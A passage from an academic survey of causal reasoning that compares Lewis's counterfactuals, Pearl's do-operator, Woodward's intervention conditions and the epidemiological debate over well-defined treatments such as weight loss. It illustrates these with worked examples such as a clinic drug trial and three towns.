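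Although a surgery resembles a small miracle, Lewis's weights and the do-operator can give different answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability* describes the general case, in which one event causes many others. For example, suppose the squad has twenty riflemen, and a drummer also starts playing at the captain's signal. The captain signalled, and we ask whether the drummer would have played if no rifleman had shot. If we use the do-operator to set all twenty variables to "does not shoot", the captain still signals and the drummer plays. On Lewis's theory, the riflemen could all fail to shoot because of twenty separate miracles, one per rifleman, or because of a single, slightly earlier miracle that stops the captain from signalling. The world with the single miracle matches our past for slightly less time, but with enough riflemen it is the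 closer world, and in it the drummer is silent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the interventionist answer as intuitively correct. It clearly is correct for someone planning to jam twenty rifles. But if twenty trained soldiers had all held their fire, most people would guess that they had received no signal, and psychologists have found that people use such backtracking reasoning when they judge causes. The disagreement shows that the two theories differ in more than notation, but it does not settle which is better for ordinary speech.

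### Where the logics agree

We can also compare the theories as logics by asking which inferences are valid in every structural model and which are valid for every ordering of worlds. David Galles and Pearl named three important inferences of this kind.

Effectiveness means that a variable we set to a value has that value. If somebody makes rifleman A shoot, then A shoots, whatever the captain does.

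Composition means that forcing something that would have happened anyway makes no difference. If the captain had signalled, A would have shot and the prisoner would have died. So if the captain had signalled and somebody had also forced A to shoot, the prisoner would still have died.

Reversibility is less obvious, and concerns variables that may influence each other. Suppose nobody gave a party. If there had been a party and Otto had come, Anna would have come, and if there had been a party and Anna had come, Otto would have come. Reversibility lets us conclude that if there had been a party, both would have come. This holds whenever the equations have exactly one solution after every intervention, because "both come" satisfies Otto's equation and Anna's, and so must be that solution. Lewis's theory doesn't support the inference, because both might stay at home in the closest world with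 a party and both come in the next closest. Halpern constructs an ordering of eight worlds with this structure.

In 1998 Galles and Pearl argued that effectiveness and composition characterise structural models without feedback. Both are valid in Lewis's theory, so they concluded that, for these models, the structural approach restricts counterfactuals no more than Lewis's does. Reversibility makes a difference only when there is feedback, because otherwise at least one of the two guests ignores the other. If Anna ignores Otto, she would come to the party anyway, and Otto would follow.

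Halpern found two problems with this argument. First, it shows that structural models obey the relevant Lewisian laws, so Lewis's framework adds nothing to what the models already require, whereas Galles and Pearl claimed that the models add nothing to Lewis's framework. Second, models without feedback satisfy reversibility, which some orderings of worlds violate, so the models do impose an extra restriction. Pearl told Halpern in 2010 that the words "for recursive models", meaning models without feedback, were supposed to apply to both sides of the comparison. Halpern worked out what an ordering of worlds without feedback would be and proved that the claim is correct on this reading. Every structural model without feedback corresponds to such an ordering, and the same counterfactual laws hold for both, as long as the if-clause contains no "or".

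The second problem is in the proof. Galles and Pearl went through Lewis's axioms one by one and set aside an axiom about sentences with "or" in the if-clause as irrelevant, since interventions don't have that form. To show that such axioms matter, Halpern gives an example with three variables, which we can recast as guests:

- if Otto had come, Anna would have come and Waldo would not;
- if Anna had come, Waldo would have come and Otto would not;
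- if Waldo had come, Otto would have come and Anna would not.

No ordering of worlds makes all three true. Take a closest world in which at least one of them comes, and suppose Otto is there. It must also be a closest world in which Otto comes, so Anna is there and Waldo is not. But then it is also a closest world in which Anna comes, so Waldo must be there, which is a contradiction. A contradiction also follows if we start with Anna or Waldo. The argument begins and ends with statements about single guests, but the steps in between use a disjunction, "at least one of them comes".

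Yet a set of equations can make all three sentences true. Otto comes exactly when Waldo does and Anna doesn't, Anna comes exactly when Otto does and Waldo doesn't, and Waldo comes exactly when Anna does and Otto doesn't. Without an intervention, nobody comes. If we force any one of them to come, the equations have a single solution, which agrees with the three sentences. So models with feedback can support sets of counterfactuals that closest worlds cannot, even when every intervention has a unique result.

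Halpern doubts that this matters much in practice, and knows of no interesting real situation with this structure. The philosopher Jiji Zhang worked out exactly when a model with feedback obeys Lewis's axioms, in the restricted form that interventions can express. The equations must always have a solution, and if setting X to x allows a solution in which Y is y, then setting both must not introduce any new solutions. The example of the three guests satisfies both conditions, so a model can obey all of these restricted axioms and still correspond to no ordering of worlds.

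### "If this or that had happened"

In Lewis's theory, we evaluate a counterfactual with "or" in its if-clause like any other, by going to the closest worlds in which the clause is true. Surgery doesn't work here, because "A or B shoots" doesn't supply a definite value for either variable. Yet some of these counterfactuals are obviously true, such as "If the captain had given no signal but A or B had shot, the prisoner would have died."

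R. A. Briggs extended structural models to cover such sentences. On Briggs's rule, C would follow from "A or B" exactly when it would follow from A, from B, and from both together. In *Causality Without Causal Models*, Halpern and Pass (2025) see no clear reason to adopt this rule and note that Briggs doesn't try to justify it. Briggs also admits that the rule validates an inference most authors reject, from "if A or B were so, C would be so" to "if A were so, C would be so".

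The inference conflicts with Lewis's example, in which the party would have been lively had Otto come, but dreary had he come with Anna. "Otto comes" is logically equivalent to "Otto comes with Anna or Otto comes without Anna". If we put the longer phrase in the if-clause, the inference implies that the party would have been lively had Otto come with Anna, which is false. Anyone who accepts Briggs's rule must therefore deny that we can always replace an if-clause with a logically equivalent one.

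Pearl explored another solution, which uses Lewis's method of imaging. Each possible world has a probability, and when we suppose that A is true, the probability of the worlds where A is false must move to the worlds where A is true. Ordinary conditioning distributes it among those worlds in proportion to the probability they already have. Imaging instead moves the probability of each excluded world to the closest worlds where A is true.

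In the clinic example, 40% of patients neither exercise nor take the drug, and 10% exercise without taking it. Two worlds count as close here if they agree about everything the drug does not affect, which in this case is whether the patient exercises. Imaging on everyone taking the drug therefore moves the 40% to the non-exercisers who take it and the 10% to the exercisers who take it. Each group then makes up half of the patients, and 60% recover, as under do(X = 1). Conditioning would instead move four fifths of the combined 50% to the exercisers, which gives the 72% recovery rate in the records. Pearl proves that imaging and do(x) always agree for models without feedback, provided that worlds with the same past count as equally close and tied worlds receive probability in proportion to what they had. So one can read a similarity measure into the do-operator, as Pearl said.

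Unlike surgery, imaging also gives an answer for "x₂ or x₃", but Pearl doubts that we should trust it. For example, a traveller has eaten badly and wishes they had asked the taxi driver for either of the other two restaurants in town. Left to choose, drivers take 80% of customers to restaurant 1, where the traveller ate, and 10% each to restaurants 2 and 3. If we know only this, imaging implies that the traveller would have been equally likely to end up at 2 or 3.

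Suppose that a tenth of the drivers always go to restaurant 3, perhaps because it pays them. The other nine tenths go to restaurant 1 eight times out of nine and otherwise to restaurant 2. These habits produce the same 80%, 10% and 10%. But if the traveller rules out restaurant 1, the first group still goes to 3 and everyone else goes to 2, so the chance of ending up at restaurant 2 is 90%. Single interventions do not have this problem. If the traveller had asked for restaurant 2, the quality of the meal would not depend on the driver.

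Pearl shows that imaging on "x₂ or x₃" amounts to a particular policy, in which somebody looks at the circumstances and then chooses between the two options in the usual ratio. The speaker may have had a different policy in mind. Pearl says structural models are limited "to keep us tuned to physical reality". Pearl also gives the other side a good reply, that someone who really believes there are two kinds of driver should believe in the 90% too. Without such knowledge, the structural account still gives a range, from the result of one option to the result of the other. The range is a single value for the riflemen, because the prisoner dies whichever of them shoots, but it may be wide for the restaurants, and reporting a single number would hide that.

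### Rebuilding Lewis's weights from equations

In *Structural Equations and Beyond* (2014), Franz Huber starts from Lewis's account and gives every possible world a whole number for its distance from the actual one. A world here is an assignment of values to all the variables in a model. Huber then states precise versions of Lewis's weights as two constraints on these distances.

The first constraint is that worlds which violate the model's equations are further away, and that violating an equation early in the causal order puts a world further away than violating any number of later equations that depend on it. This isn't enough by itself. Suppose lightning caused a forest fire. We want to say that there would still have been lightning without the fire. But a world with lightning and no fire violates the equation for fire, while a world with neither violates nothing, so the first constraint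 makes the world without lightning closer. Huber therefore adds a second constraint, that worlds which change more of the model's background facts (here, the lightning) are further away, and gives it priority over the first.

Huber proves that if a model without feedback satisfies both constraints, closest worlds and equations give the same truth value to every sentence that the equations can evaluate. But the constraints change Lewis's order of priorities. In the example of the twenty riflemen, Lewis's weights favour a world where one miracle stops the captain, whereas Huber's constraints favour a world with twenty late miracles, where the drummer plays, as under the do-operator.

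The distances also give truth values to sentences that surgery cannot handle. Suppose lightning struck and an arsonist dropped a match, and either alone would have started the fire. On Huber's theory, the sentence "If there had been no lightning or no match, there would still have been a fire" is true, because the closest worlds lack only one of the two. Briggs's rule makes it false, because it also requires a fire when both are missing. Both use the same equations, so the equations don't determine which is right.

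Huber's larger aim is a single theory of counterfactuals and of what is normal. People usually say that an arsonist's match was a cause of the fire. But if a bodyguard puts an antidote in a drink that nobody has poisoned, people do not say that the antidote caused the drinker's survival, although the equations in the two cases have the same form. Several authors explain the difference by adding a ranking of normal and abnormal events to the model. Huber obtains both that ranking and the counterfactuals from the same distances, which Huber treats as basic and not as measures of similarity. This avoids objections like Hájek's, but it gives up Lewis's ambition to explain where the ordering comes from.

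More recent work is less concerned with choosing between the frameworks. Halpern and Pass take Halpern and Pearl's definition of causation for structural models and restate it for any theory of counterfactuals. Roughly, A caused B if, with some other actual fact held fixed, B would not have happened without A. If Suzy's rock breaks a bottle just before Billy's would have, the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, it would not have broken without her throw. The restated definition works with closest worlds, including orderings that allow backtracking, and agrees with the original in structural models. Users must supply a theory of counterfactuals that they are comfortable with. *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (2025) does without interventions altogether. It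 also cites a distance that Galles and Pearl defined by counting the interventions that separate two worlds.

The worlds in Halpern's and Huber's proofs contain much less than Lewis's, which are complete histories. The clinic's three yes-or-no variables give only eight worlds, and these leave out the nurses, as the clinic's model does. Lewis's worlds include the nurses. In the closest world where the clinic decides to give everyone the drug, the nurses presumably chat to patients as usual, and 72% recover. So Lewis's theory can answer the clinic's question without anybody listing the side effects, but the answer does not settle whether the clinic carried out do(X = 1).

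## Woodward's account: which events in the world count as interventions

To settle whether the clinic carried out do(X = 1), we need a test that applies to what the clinic did. The philosopher James Woodward proposed one in *Making Things Happen* (2003). He uses the word "intervention" for events in the world and lists the causal properties an event must have to count as one.

The idea grew out of older theories that explained causes as means to ends. Peter Menzies and Huw Price published one in 1993, on which A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, Woodward objects that freedom is the wrong property to look for. Suppose an experimenter freely decides to set a barometer's dial by hand to match the measured air pressure. The dial does not cause storms, but low readings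 will still go with them because the experimenter's free choice of setting depended on air pressure, which is a cause of storms.

### Four conditions and a drug trial

Suppose the clinic runs a trial in which somebody tosses a coin for each patient. Heads means the drug, and tails means a dummy pill that looks the same. Call the toss I, taking the drug X, and recovery Y. The philosopher Michael Baumgartner, in *Interdefining Causation and Intervention*, quotes Woodward's definition in full. In outline, I is an "intervention variable" for X with respect to Y if:

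1. I causes X;
2. for some values of I, X depends only on I and no longer on its other causes;
3. every causal path from I to Y goes through X;
4. I is statistically independent of anything that causes Y by a path that does not go through X.

An intervention in Woodward's sense happens when the variable I takes a value that gives X a particular value. If the trial meets all four conditions, and the clinic's original model is right about the drug, then 60% of patients recover on the drug and 30% on the dummy, as before.

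The trial fails condition 1 if the pharmacist loses the list and hands out pills from whichever box is open. The toss then makes no difference to who takes the drug, and the two groups will recover at the same rate even if the drug works.

It fails condition 2 if patients fall back on their habits. Suppose half the non-exercisers assigned to the drug never take it, and half the exercisers assigned to the dummy buy the drug elsewhere. Recovery is then 52.5% in the drug group and 37.5% in the dummy group, a gap of 15 points. Comparing patients who took the drug with those who did not gives a gap of 50 points, but exercise accounts for much of it. The share of patients who took the drug is 50 percentage points higher in the drug group than in the dummy group, and dividing 15 by 0.5 gives the drug's effect of 30 points. Pearl used the same method to calculate the effect of smoking from an advertising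 ban, and it works here because the drug helps everybody equally. Baumgartner and Isabelle Drouet, in *Identifying intervention variables*, call condition 2 the least significant of the four. Frederick Eberhardt and Richard Scheines call a variable that meets only the other three a soft intervention variable, and have shown that it can still reveal a good deal.

A broken blind violates condition 3. If the nurses know who is getting the real drug and talk 80% of those patients into exercising, 72% of the drug group recover and the gap grows to 42 points. The toss now affects recovery through the nurses as well as through the pills. It is also correlated with exercise, so condition 4 fails too. Woodward's own example is a placebo effect, where being given a treatment helps patients although the drug does nothing.

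Whether condition 3 allows a drug's side effects depends on what X is. If X is taking the drug, whatever the drug does to the body lies on a path through X, so condition 3 allows it. This holds even if the drug gives patients a dry mouth, they guess from this that they have the real pills, and the guess cheers them up. A trial organiser would call this a broken blind, but by Woodward's conditions it is part of the effect of taking the drug. Side effects can violate condition 3 if X is instead a condition that the drug is supposed to alter. Baumgartner and Drouet describe researchers who give patients an anti-depression drug to find out whether depression causes insomnia. If the drug also makes people sleepy, it affects insomnia by a path that doesn't go through depression, and the experiment fails condition 3.

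The trial fails condition 4 if a doctor overrides the coin toss and gives the drug mainly to patients who exercise. If 80% of the drug group and 20% of the dummy group exercise, then 72% and 18% recover, respectively, which is the same misleading 54-point gap as in the clinic's records.

### Who or what intervenes

The conditions do not require a human agent. Suppose a flood closes the road to one of two similar villages for a month, so that patients there cannot get the drug. The flood meets the conditions if it affects recovery only by cutting off the drug and if its location was unrelated to the villagers' health. Scientists call such events natural experiments. The conditions therefore also apply to causes in places no human could reach, which the theory of Menzies and Price struggled to account for.

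Woodward always defines an intervention on X with respect to a particular Y. The nurses' conversations spoil the trial as a test of the drug's effect on recovery, but probably not as a test of its effect on urine colour. Pearl's do(X = 1) is not defined relative to a second variable, and it yields predictions for every variable in the model. An action that matches do(X = 1) throughout a model would have to meet Woodward's conditions with respect to every other variable in it, which would be hard to achieve in a clinic.

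Woodward also reads a claim such as "if an intervention set X to x, Y would be y" as covering all interventions of that kind, at least within the circumstances the model is meant for. On Lewis's theory, only the closest worlds matter. Suppose patients can take the drug at breakfast or at bedtime, both ways meet the four conditions, and only the breakfast dose works. The claim that patients would recover if they took the drug may be true on Lewis's theory, because they would take it at breakfast, but it is false on Woodward's reading.

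In the two doctors' case, Woodward's conditions imply that if the nurses' talk raised the share of exercisers, handing out the pills was not an intervention on the drug with respect to recovery, and the 72% does not count against the colleague's prediction of 60%. If the drug itself got people exercising, the 72% does count against it. Baumgartner and Drouet point to a dispute of the same form between Louis Pasteur and Félix Pouchet over whether life can arise spontaneously. Experimenters heated air, filtered it through cotton or passed it through sulphuric acid to remove any living thing from it. Those who believed in spontaneous generation could answer that the treatment had also destroyed a lifeless ingredient from which life would have grown.

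### Woodward against Pearl

In a 2003 review of Pearl's *Causality* in *Economics and Philosophy*, Woodward argued that the surgical interventions Pearl describes are rare in practice, and that Pearl's definition does not help experimenters identify which experiments would reveal causes. The encyclopedia entry adds the more technical objection that Pearl's surgery on X must leave every other mechanism unchanged, apparently including any mechanism that connects X to Y. Using interventions to explain what it is for X to cause Y would then assume part of the answer. Woodward's four conditions do not mention the link from X to Y.

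Pearl published a reply in the same issue. His later reply to Cartwright, that scientists can often infer the result of a surgery from feasible experiments, also answers the complaint about rarity. In the trial where patients fell back on their habits, for example, the 15 and 50 points are enough to calculate the 30. But the calculation assumes that the toss affects recovery only through the treatment, which is what Woodward's condition 3 requires. So Pearl does not need perfect experiments, but he still needs something like Woodward's conditions to say which imperfect ones are good enough.

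Pearl and Woodward also differ over interventions that nobody could carry out. The moon's gravity causes the tides. In Pearl's framework, we can set the moon's pull to a new value and calculate the tides without asking how the pull came to change. For Woodward, there has to be a possible event that changes it, and any real process that moved the moon, such as the approach of another massive body, might well pull on the oceans too, which would violate condition 3. Woodward answers that the event need not be physically possible, as long as a well-supported theory, here Newton's, lets us work out what would happen if the moon's pull alone were different.

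This is a generous notion of possibility, and it brings Woodward much closer to Pearl. Woodward still sees an advantage in this notion, for a reason he credits to the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock in a note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If setting a variable means only putting a number into an equation, we could rewrite the equation with the moon's pull on the left and the tides on the right, set the tides, and calculate a change in the moon's pull. Woodward can reject the rewritten equation because no possible intervention on the tides would alter the moon's pull. Pearl can reject it too, because his equations have a direction, but the modeller supplies that direction.

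### Is the definition circular?

Woodward uses causation to define interventions, and interventions to define direct causation. On his account, X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if some possible intervention on X would change Y or its probability while other interventions hold the remaining variables fixed.

Woodward admits that this rules out defining causes in non-causal terms. He says critics have understated the problem, because an intervention must not only cause X but also meet several further causal conditions. But he denies that the circularity is vicious. To judge whether the coin toss qualifies as an intervention, one needs to know whether it affects who takes the drug and whether it could affect recovery by another route, but not whether the drug causes recovery. If that last piece of knowledge were necessary, Woodward adds, it would be hard to see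 how anyone learned anything from an experiment.

The theory also has substantive consequences. It implies that a gardener's failure to water a plant can cause its death, because the plant would have lived if something had made the gardener water it. This conflicts with theories that require a physical process from cause to effect. Baumgartner accepts that the theory has strong consequences of this kind, and reports that most writers have sided with Woodward on circularity, though Henk de Regt and Michael Strevens have not.

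The clinic is a harder case than the usual examples because it is unclear which path exercise lies on. If more patients exercise once everyone has the drug, either the nurses persuaded them, which violates condition 3, or the drug gave them energy, which does not. We can't tell which without knowing whether the drug causes exercise, and that is part of the question of how the drug affects recovery. The clinic can find out by having the same nurses give other patients dummy pills and the same encouragement, but then it has to make sure that the new experiment meets the four conditions.

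### Certifying one intervention with another

Baumgartner argues that if we use only Woodward's two definitions, we can never establish that an event is an intervention, because each check requires another. Suppose we want to establish that the toss, I₁, is an intervention variable for taking the drug. The toss must cause patients to take the drug. By Woodward's definition of a cause, this means that some possible intervention on the toss, I₂, would change who takes the drug. But I₂ must cause the result of the toss, so there must be a possible intervention I₃ on I₂, and so on. Condition 3 starts another series. To check that the toss does not affect recovery by a side route, we have to hold drug-taking fixed with a separate intervention, I₅, and then establish that I₅ is itself an intervention.

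Woodward replied to Strevens that we plainly know that some events count as interventions, such as coin tosses in randomised trials. Baumgartner agrees, but asks how we know. Applying Woodward's definitions only restarts the series. Nor can we rely on a rule of thumb. A jeweller may judge from its price that a ring is gold, but price is a good guide only because chemists can test some rings and confirm that they are gold. Nobody has ever confirmed an intervention by applying Woodward's definitions alone, so we have nothing to check a rule of thumb against. Baumgartner concludes that people who are sure about the coin must understand causes in some other way.

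Simply assuming that the toss qualifies does not help much. Baumgartner imagines data on four variables, I, X, Y and Z, where the only independencies are that any two of I, Y and Z are independent given X. Four graphs fit these data. X may cause the other three, or any one of the three may cause X, which then causes the remaining two. If we assume that I is an intervention variable for X, only one graph remains, but if we assume this of Y instead, a different one remains. The data fit both graphs, so the choice between them rests on the assumption, which needs to be justified.

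Baumgartner and Drouet look for the justification in probabilities. On a theory that Patrick Suppes proposed in 1970, roughly, an earlier event causes a later one if it makes the later one more likely and no third factor explains the increase. By that standard, the toss causes patients to take the drug, and it does not affect recovery directly if knowing its result doesn't help predict recovery once we know who took the drug. The argument stops after a few steps because probabilities are not defined in terms of interventions. Suppes's theory has well-known faults, such as failing to count causes that make their effects less likely, but more refined versions could serve the same purpose.

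Under their usual assumptions, standard algorithms that learn causal graphs from undisturbed data cannot establish that I is an intervention on X with respect to Y without also settling whether X causes Y. Suppose such an algorithm establishes that I causes X and has no other connection with Y. Then, provided that no effects happen to cancel out, I and Y will be correlated if and only if X causes Y, so researchers can tell from the same data whether X causes Y, without doing the experiment. Baumgartner and Drouet prove that this holds for every pattern these algorithms can produce. They avoid the problem by making weaker assumptions, and only about the particular variables involved. Researchers can then establish that I is an intervention while the effect of X on Y remains open, so the experiment is worth doing.

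The regress argument concerns what we can establish, and does less damage to the definition itself. The toss either reached any patient by a side route or did not, even if nobody can prove which from Woodward's definitions. An endless supply of possible interventions on the coin is not absurd either, since one can push the thumb that tosses it, act on whatever pushes the thumb, and so on. But the regress does weaken the claim that the account shows experimenters how to find causes, which was Woodward's advantage over Pearl. An experimenter who uses the four conditions needs causal knowledge from elsewhere about coins, nurses and dummy pills. According to Baumgartner, Pearl's version doesn't start the regress because it takes causation as a basic notion and does not define it by interventions.

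### Miracles in place of interventions

To avoid the circularity in Woodward's account, *Of Miracles and Interventions* (Glynn 2013) keeps causal models but replaces Woodward's interventions with miracles like Lewis's, which can be described without mentioning causes. To ask whether the drug caused a recovery, we consider worlds where a small violation of natural law stops the patient from taking it.

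Lewis's own ranking of worlds cannot be used to choose the miracles, because it gives the wrong answer about the drummer and the twenty riflemen. It ranks a world where one miracle silences the captain above a world where twenty miracles stop the riflemen. An earlier draft by Glynn instead stipulates that the worlds that matter are those in which each event named in the if-clause fails to happen because of its own miracle, at the moment it would have happened. In those worlds, the captain still signals and the drummer plays.

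Miracles that occur so late have side effects. In an example of Woodward's, a driver is late for an appointment because the car is in the left lane and cannot reach an exit on the right. But if the car had miraculously jumped into the right lane, other drivers might have swerved or crashed into it, and the driver would have been late anyway. Woodward's condition 3 excludes such a jump unless further miracles suppress its side effects. Glynn gets the same result by holding facts fixed. For Glynn, the left lane caused the lateness if the driver would have been on time had the car jumped while some actual facts about what happened in between, such as that nobody swerved or crashed, stayed the same.

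Glynn acknowledges two drawbacks. Stipulating which worlds matter means giving up Lewis's hope of deriving them from a general theory of counterfactuals, and it rules out causes that come after their effects. The draft has a further problem, because it allows any set of facts to be held fixed. Suppose the driver stays in the left lane, has no exit to take and arrives on time, and would also have arrived on time in the right lane. If we hold fixed only some irrelevant fact, such as the weather, the jump to the right lane causes a crash and the driver is late. Staying in the left lane then wrongly counts as a cause of arriving on time.

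Woodward replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Recent Criticisms of the Interventionist Account* that without causal information it is unclear where to insert the miracles. The draft places them at the time of the event in question, but the example of the punctual driver suggests that timing isn't enough. Glynn's miracles are also of little use to the clinic, which cannot perform them. They may help define what it would be for the drug to cause recovery, but to find out whether its trial measured that effect, the clinic still has to ask what else the nurses did.

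## The view that do(x) must name a treatment someone could give

The clinic could have avoided some of this trouble by deciding beforehand what the nurses would do. "Give everyone the drug" could mean posting the pills without comment or sending a nurse who also talks about exercise, and the two may lead to different recovery rates. Many statisticians and epidemiologists think a question about the drug's effect is vague until someone specifies the treatment.

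This view grew out of an account of causation modelled on experiments. In the potential-outcome framework, which Jerzy Neyman introduced in 1923 and Donald Rubin developed in the 1970s, each patient in a drug trial has two potential outcomes before the trial begins. Y(1) is the outcome if the patient gets the drug, Y(0) is the outcome if not, and the drug's effect on that patient is the difference between them. Nobody can observe both, so researchers estimate the average difference across a group instead.

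These definitions make sense only for a patient who could have received either treatment. The statistician Paul Holland concluded in 1986 that there is "no causation without manipulation". Suppose a woman did well in an exam. In Holland's view, coaching could be a cause because her teacher could have withheld it, but being a woman could not, because it is an attribute that nobody could have assigned to her.

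### Three ways to lose weight

Most of the dispute concerns cases between coaching and sex, such as body weight, which people can change only by doing something else. In 2008 the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman argued that observational studies of obesity and death do not answer a clear question. Pearl (2018) quotes their two reasons in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*: researchers do not say which interventions on body mass index, or BMI (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres), they are comparing, and different ways of reaching the same BMI might lead to different outcomes for the same person. A diet, an exercise programme and an operation can each lower someone's BMI from 35 to 25, but exercise also strengthens the heart, and operations can go wrong.

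The technical complaint is about consistency, the assumption that a person who received treatment x has the outcome they would have had if given x. In symbols, if X = x, then Y = Y(x). Researchers need this assumption because they want to know about Y(x) but have recorded only Y. Suppose someone with a BMI of 25 is still alive after ten years. Their survival is evidence about Y(25) only if they would have had the same outcome however they reached that BMI. If they would have lived after reaching it by exercise but died after reaching it by surgery, Y(25) does not have one value. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* quotes Hernán and Taubman, who call such an outcome "too vague a concept".

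This example uses invented figures to show how much the method of losing weight can matter. Suppose that 12% of obese people who stay obese die within ten years. Among those who reach a healthy weight, the figure is 10% for those who diet, 6% for those who exercise and 14% for those who have surgery. Suppose also that chance decides who uses which method, so hidden differences between people don't distort the comparison. Three towns differ only in how popular each method is.

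| | Risk of death | Town A | Town B | Town C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diet | 10% | 20% of people | 50% | 10% |
| Exercise | 6% | 70% | 10% | 10% |
| Surgery | 14% | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| Deaths among all who lost weight | | 7.6% | 11.2% | 12.8% |
| Difference from staying obese | | −4.4 points | −0.8 points | +0.8 points |

A researcher in Town A will report that losing weight prevents deaths, and a researcher in Town C that it causes them, though neither has overlooked a confounder or miscalculated. Tyler VanderWeele and Hernán call diet, exercise and surgery "versions" of the treatment. They showed that each town's figure is the effect of a policy that assigns the versions at random in the town's existing proportions. The figure for Town A is therefore a good forecast if the mix of versions there stays the same, and a bad one if the mayor plans to pay for surgery.

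Obesity itself has versions. Rhian Daniel and colleagues, who defend Hernán's approach in *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, point out that "had there been no obesity" leaves open whether people would have lost weight from the waist or the hips, which probably matters for heart disease. Sometimes only one side of a comparison has this problem. *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources*, a 2026 paper on liver transplants, treats transplants as having several versions because donor livers vary in quality, but it treats going without a transplant as having only one.

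Some researchers who estimate the effects of weight loss acknowledge the difficulty. *The potential impact fraction of population weight reduction scenarios on non-communicable diseases*, a 2024 study of Belgium, estimates the effect of a lower BMI on chronic disease. It concedes that this assumes every way of lowering BMI has the same effect, which it considers unlikely. It adds that a vague intervention makes it harder to choose which confounders to adjust for. The confounders depend on the method, because the traits associated with choosing surgery differ from those associated with taking up exercise.

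### How much must one specify?

"Exercise" also has versions, such as running and swimming, and running has its own versions. Hernán asks only that researchers specify the treatment until no vagueness remains that would matter for the outcome. Epidemiologists often do this by describing the randomised trial they would have liked to run. If 6% of runners and 6% of swimmers die, there is no need to tell them apart, but judging that requires a good deal of knowledge about running, swimming and hearts. Hernán accepts this, and writes on a Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health page that subject-matter knowledge is necessary for asking causal questions as well as for answering them.

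Jan Vandenbroucke, Alex Broadbent and Neil Pearce objected in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* that, on this view, states such as obesity, high blood pressure or carrying a gene that raises the risk of cancer would no longer count as causes. VanderWeele and others answered that an intervention has to be well defined but need not be humanly feasible. In their *Authors' Reply*, Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016) ask what makes an intervention well defined, and note that much of the theoretical and teaching work in this field uses only feasible examples. *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* lists the philosopher Woodward, alongside Holland, Hernán and VanderWeele, among those who accept the requirement that interventions be well defined, and reports much debate about which interventions qualify.

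### Pearl on consistency and Lady Nature

Pearl denies that a vague treatment can make consistency fail, because in a structural causal model consistency is a theorem. Suppose the equations give X the value x for some person. If we replace the equation for X with X = x, every other equation has the same inputs as before, so Y has the same value. The outcome under do(X = x) is therefore the person's actual outcome. This is a case of composition, the principle that forcing a variable to take the value it would have had anyway makes no difference. Consistency also holds in Lewis's theory, because every world is closer to itself than any other world is.

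The theorem is correct, but it only compares one solution of the equations with another. Weinberger (2022), in *Comparing Rubin and Pearl's causal modelling frameworks*, discusses a model in which a job programme makes participants more employable. People forced to attend might resent it and gain nothing. Pearl would answer that, if so, nobody should accept the model for those people. But a researcher studying a voluntary programme may have no opinion about people forced to attend, and may not want to form one. VanderWeele therefore treats consistency as an empirical assumption, to check case by case. Weinberger sees this as a choice between models that cover more situations and models that require fewer commitments. I think that is right, and it means that Pearl's theorem only turns the doubt about consistency in the obesity case into a doubt about whether the equation for death is correct.

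Pearl's distinction between a state and the means of bringing it about is more helpful. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, do(obesity = x) is the smallest change that sets obesity to x and leaves diet, exercise and everything else as they were. Pearl imagines "Lady Nature herself" making this change, for instance by adding 1% to the fat content of a certain muscle and watching how the body responds. The effect of a diet can be studied with do(diet) instead.

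In the towns, suppose that being a healthy weight in itself lowers the risk of death by 3 points. Dieting adds 1 point, perhaps because people lose muscle, exercise subtracts 3 more, and surgery adds 5. These numbers reproduce the death rates of 10%, 6% and 14%. Under Pearl's do(healthy weight), the risk is 12 − 3 = 9% in every town, although none of the three methods produces that rate.

But the table isn't enough to calculate the 9%. If being a healthy weight lowered the risk by 5 points, while dieting added 3, exercise took off 1 and surgery added 7, the table would be the same but do(healthy weight) would give 7%. To find out which set of effects is right, researchers could look at people who exercise and stay obese. If 9% of them die, exercise lowers the risk by 3 points, and if 11% die, it lowers the risk by only 1. This works if the effects are additive and these people are otherwise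 like the rest. Pearl likewise says that researchers can sometimes infer the effect of obesity from experiments on diet, but only if they first accept that obesity has an effect.

Pearl compares obesity to the pressure of a gas. Nobody can change the pressure in a tyre without changing its volume, its temperature or the amount of air in it, yet everyone agrees that tyre pressure affects how bumpy the ride is. Pearl adds that, by Hernán and Taubman's criterion, blood pressure would have no well-defined effect on any organ, and it would be strange for doctors to measure it. The tyre example works because physicists know that the force on the tyre's wall depends on the pressure and not on how the pressure came about. Hernán and Taubman doubt that the effect of BMI on the body is likewise independent of how a person reached that BMI.

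Pearl largely agrees with them about BMI. He regards it as a coarse proxy for obesity, which should ideally be described by many factors. Treating waist fat and hip fat as separate variables removes much of the vagueness that Daniel and colleagues describe, but only because it describes X more precisely. Total cholesterol should be split up in the same way, because it combines kinds of cholesterol with different effects on the heart. Both sides want more detail, Pearl about the state itself and Hernán about how people get there.

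In the discussion below *Causation without Manipulation* (2015), a post on the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, Pearl compares setting X = x to taking a partial derivative, which is well defined whether or not the equations describe a real engine. Pearl writes that the operation has "nothing to do with interventions in the real world", but adds that it can represent any action that disturbs only the mechanism that determines X. For other actions, the modeller has to include the side effects in the model, and Pearl says nobody can predict the effects of a policy whose side effects no one suspected. Hernán asks for similar details, but wants them before anyone poses the question, whereas Pearl wants them when someone applies the model.

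### What a number for do(obesity) is good for

Hernán and those who agree with him can still ask why anyone should calculate the effect of something nobody can do. *On the Interpretation of do(x)* (Pearl, 2019) gives three uses for such a calculation.

The number can serve as an upper limit on what future treatments could achieve by changing X. If a healthy weight lowers the risk of death by 3 percentage points, a drug that changes only weight will save at most three people in a hundred. If a treatment lowers the risk by more than that, as exercise does with a 6-point reduction, some of the benefit must come from something other than weight. A company deciding whether to look for weight-loss drugs would want to know this limit before any such drug exists.

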